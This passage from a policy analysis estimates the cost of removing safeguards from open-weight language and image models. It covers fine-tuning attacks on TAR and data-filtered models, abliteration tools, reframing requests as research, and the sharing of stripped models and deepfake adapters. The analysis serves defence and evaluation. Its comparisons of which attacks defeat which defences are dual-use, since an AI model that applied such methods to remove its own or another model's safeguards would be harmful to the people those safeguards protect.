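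| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Forget-set texts | 1,000 | About 40 minutes on one H100 | Hazardous biology, best of five runs: 25% → over 60% | 11 points of MMLU, nearly all mathematics |
| PATCHER, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 200 harmful examples, 800 maths problems | 2,000 | – | Compliance afterwards: 18–71% | – |
| Data filtering, 6.9B language model | 24,453 biology papers, read twice | About 10,000 | About 8.5 hours on one H200 | Resisted for most or all of the run | Up to 2 points of MMLU |
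| Data filtering, 3B protein model | The removed viral proteins | – | 12–20 hours on one H100, under $80 | Caught up with the unfiltered model | Almost none |

Only the rows for TAR and the filtered language model are complete, and the computing costs in both are estimates. ResAlign, RepNoise and PATCHER are designed to make recovery harder, but there is no figure for how much it takes to undo any of them.

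The available prices cover different things. The $200 for Llama 2-Chat included generating the training data, while the $80 for the protein model paid only for computing. The results also differ, because removing refusals makes a model's existing knowledge available, whereas the protein researchers had to teach their model material that was new to it.

### From operations to dollars

The attack on the filtered language models by O'Brien and colleagues is the easiest to price. By the previous section's estimate, one run needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the same rule, training the model in the first place, on 550 billion tokens, needed

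6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

The attack therefore took about 0.06% as much computation as the original training.

The rough calculation in the previous section suggests that the reported 17 hours on two H200 chips covered all four attack runs. If so, the runs used 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 each. Rental prices vary, but Maiwald and colleagues' protein experiments took up to 20 hours on an H100 for under $80, which implies a price of less than $4 an hour. At an assumed $4, one attack cost $34 and all four cost $136. An H200 usually rents for somewhat more than an H100, so these figures may be a little low. They still fit Casper and colleagues' view that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

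Each step took about three seconds. The best earlier defences have withstood roughly 300 steps in outside tests, which would cost about $1 on the same model. Filtering multiplied the number of steps by more than thirty, but this raised the cost only from about $1 to $34.

Fine-tuning a model 100 times as large on the same amount of text would take 100 times as many operations and cost the attacker about $3,400 per run. The studies of protein models and medical text disagree on whether larger models need more or less text to recover.

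### What the developer and the users pay

O'Brien and colleagues' filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which comes to about $11,500 at the same assumed price. The filter needed only 0.83% as many operations as training one model. At the speed of the attack runs, the filter's operations would have taken under 130 chip-hours, so it cost more than 20 times what the percentage suggests. One reason may be that the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, and rented chips cost the same when they are idle.

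Spending $11,500 on filtering to impose a cost of $34 is a better bargain than it sounds, because the developer can train several models on the same filtered text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The cost of filtering also depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

Erasing a concept from an image model takes much less compute. *Z-Erase* (2026), a method for newer transformer-based image generators, takes about 35 minutes per concept on one H20 chip, compared with about 20 for plain fine-tuning. The extra time goes into limiting damage to other pictures. Adapting an erasure method to a new kind of model may take more effort than running it, whereas LoRA needs no such redesign. Li and colleagues, who developed CeFlune, list 23 erasure methods. Only six had a version for Flux, and only two had one for Stable Diffusion 3.

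O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a language-model defence, out of their comparison partly because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. TAR also lowers the model's MMLU score by 11 points and removes nearly all of its ability to solve word problems. Users bear that loss every time they run the model, whereas an attacker only has to fine-tune it once.

### Why step counts mislead

The amount of work in a training step depends on how many examples it uses. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 texts per step, while Qi and colleagues used 32 or 64 when they re-tested TAR. The filtered model was trained for 10,000 steps of 16 texts, or 160,000 texts in total, compared with 64,000 for 1,000 steps of 64 texts on TAR. That is ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many texts. The Van Gogh test on image models used one picture per step. O'Brien and colleagues also compared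 attacks by steps multiplied by texts per step, and found no earlier attack on a language model of at least a billion parameters that had used more than theirs.

An attacker also pays for failed runs. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average. A 40-minute run against TAR costs about $2.70 at the assumed price, so the expected total is about $13. Searching for good settings adds to this. TamperBench (Hossain et al.) ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, and anyone who copied that search would pay for all 40.

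Neither number includes the cost of obtaining the data. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, and O'Brien and colleagues call such attacks exceptionally cheap because they require no specialist material. But O'Brien and colleagues needed thousands of relevant papers to teach the filtered models biology. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle obtaining such data is in practice.

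Removing a model's refusals requires less and less skill. In the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company says this used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it with an automated tool, sometimes within minutes. A laptop at that price can hold only a small model, so this doesn't apply to the most capable models.

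These tools use abliteration, which suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, and they need no harmful examples. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism notes that such editing gets harder as models grow and can make them less capable. Researchers have nonetheless demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

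Changing the stated reason for a harmful request costs an attacker nothing. Hadley's group put harmful requests to 27 models, nearly all with their safeguards intact. The models complied 17% of the time when the request stated an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the same request came from someone claiming to be a researcher. An attacker will use the cheapest method that works, so making fine-tuning expensive protects a model only if the other methods are expensive too.

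### One finished copy serves many people

All of these prices are for the first person to undo a safeguard. The next person can download the result.

The best count of this kind of reuse comes from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 files on a popular model-sharing site that were tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five of the files were LoRA adapters. The files came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. In a closer check of 2,083 deepfake models from two sites, 96% depicted women, and the tags and descriptions of many files suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images.

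According to descriptions and tutorials, making such an adapter takes as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes of training, although some of the most popular ones used about 200 pictures. The average file had 433 downloads, so 15 minutes of training works out to about two seconds per download.

These adapters teach a model a new face rather than restore one a developer had erased, so they are evidence of reuse but not of recovery. Download counts also don't show how many people used the files or what they made. But an adapter that restored an erased concept would be the same kind of file and just as easy to share.

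Language models without safeguards circulate in the same way. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. NPR had reported over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024, but it counted only abliterated models, so the two totals don't show growth since May. Many of the files may also be versions of the same few models. NPR cites research that abliterated models outnumber models stripped of safeguards in other ways, so most of these files probably weren't made by adapter fine-tuning.

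Platforms can make finished copies harder to find. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others still there. The image site bans models that depict minors photorealistically, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. This suggests that a platform can enforce a rule if it tries.

### Developers' claims and outside tests

The gap that Casper and colleagues found between developers' claims and outside tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two are measured in different units. Developers claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while in outside tests the defences failed after several hundred steps. At 64 texts per step, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples, so both results could be true of the same defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the effort needed to undo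 current methods much lower, at dozens of examples and a few minutes.

Direct re-tests are better evidence. Outside testers broke both TAR and RepNoise by re-running the developers' own attacks with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues have since reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they claim TAR can withstand from thousands to hundreds.

Two methods are a small sample, and researchers may choose to re-test the defences they suspect are weak. Most of the newer methods have not been independently re-tested. The 10,000-step figure for data filtering also comes from the filter's developers, O'Brien and colleagues, though they have published their models so others can check it. Tests on medical text in smaller models found that filtering had a much smaller advantage over unlearning, but those tests measured something easier to recover.

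### Rating a model like a safe

Qi and colleagues offer the TL-15 rating for safes, which covers 15 minutes of attack with common tools, only as an analogy. A similar rating for models would need to specify the kinds of modification, data, computing time and number of attempts allowed, and the score at which the safeguard counts as broken. It would also need to be based on the worst result, since a safe fails the test if any one of the permitted tools opens it.

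TAR would fail a 500-step test on those terms, because eight of the 26 attacks its developers ran recovered much of the hazardous knowledge. The filtered language models might be rated as resistant to several thousand steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers. That rating would have to exclude attacks that combine fine-tuning with a relevant paper in the prompt, because none of the defences withstood them.

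The analogy also has limits. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar finishes. Nobody interrupts an attack on a downloaded model, and an attacker who fails can start again from a fresh copy. One unlocked model can also serve everyone, while a burglar has to open each safe separately.

Even so, a rating would improve on current practice. As of their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation.

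### Image and language results compared

The results differ more by what the safeguard suppressed than by whether the model produces pictures or text.

Refusals take the least fine-tuning to remove. Training on ten harmful examples can be enough, and training on ordinary instructions often weakens refusals too. The image experiments have no real counterpart to refusals, because concept erasure is meant to change what the model can draw.

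Erased concepts and unlearned knowledge often return after training on unrelated data. A model erased with ESD drew celebrities again after fine-tuning on other people's faces, and language models recovered facts after training on the retain set. Durability depends heavily on the method for both image and language models. UCE and JensUn held up fairly well against data that did not contain the suppressed material, while ESD and gradient difference did not. Recovery is easier for both kinds of model when the training data includes examples of the suppressed material. For this reason, Li and colleagues limit their claims about SHACE, their image defence, to fine-tuning on unrelated concepts.

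The findings seem to conflict on material that was never in the training data, since an image model quickly learned an unfamiliar artist's style while the filtered language model was slow to learn biology. This difference may have little to do with whether a model handles images or text, because a style is easier to teach than a science. A fairer test would teach an image model hundreds of unfamiliar objects, or a language model one author's style.

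In both fields, adapters sometimes do more damage than full fine-tuning and sometimes less. TAR was more vulnerable to LoRA than to most full fine-tuning, and AdvUnlearn also did worse under LoRA. But UCE resisted LoRA slightly better than full fine-tuning, and training on harmless instructions damaged refusals more under full fine-tuning. A developer who tests only one could therefore miss the more effective attack.

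### Is a small rise in cost worth having?

A safeguard that repeated fine-tuning runs can break is probably still enough to protect against accidents, because someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work isn't trying to break the safeguard and won't repeat the run until it fails.

The argument for safeguards against deliberate misuse is that many people give up easily. Hadley cites research that terrorists prefer technology that is accessible, cheap and simple, which suggests that even modest obstacles could matter. But Hadley concludes that an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards already meets those criteria. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, distinguishes determined criminals, who could remove safeguards themselves, from the much larger group that a free download reaches.

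The counterargument is that the price of an attack hardly matters once someone shares the result. Suppose undoing a safeguard cost $34,000, a thousand times the estimate for the filtered model. That would be about $79 for each of 433 downloads, and most people who download such files pay nothing.

Somebody still has to spend the $34,000 first. In the deepfake study, users had tipped the makers of the 34,439 files about $1,500 in total, so most makers can't have been relying on tips. Hobbyists may well spend $34 with so little prospect of getting it back, but few would spend $34,000. A criminal group or a government might, but it would have less reason to give the result away.

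Raising the cost of an attack from $1 to $34 therefore seems unlikely to change who can undo a safeguard, but raising it to thousands of dollars could reduce the number of free copies. None of the attacks priced in the table cost that much. The most expensive cost under $500 and was on Kimi K2.5, a very large model with ordinary refusal training.

Obstacles also affect legitimate users. NPR's examples are police who simulate terrorist attacks and cybersecurity researchers, who may need a model that doesn't refuse. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that, under restrictions, only the powerful would have unrestricted models.

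Some defences make a model much less useful to ordinary users than others do. TAR added perhaps $13 to an attacker's costs but removed nearly all of a model's ability to solve word problems. Data filtering added about $34 and lowered general-knowledge scores by at most two points. Neither amount would stop a determined attacker, but filtering also kept hazardous knowledge from returning by accident.
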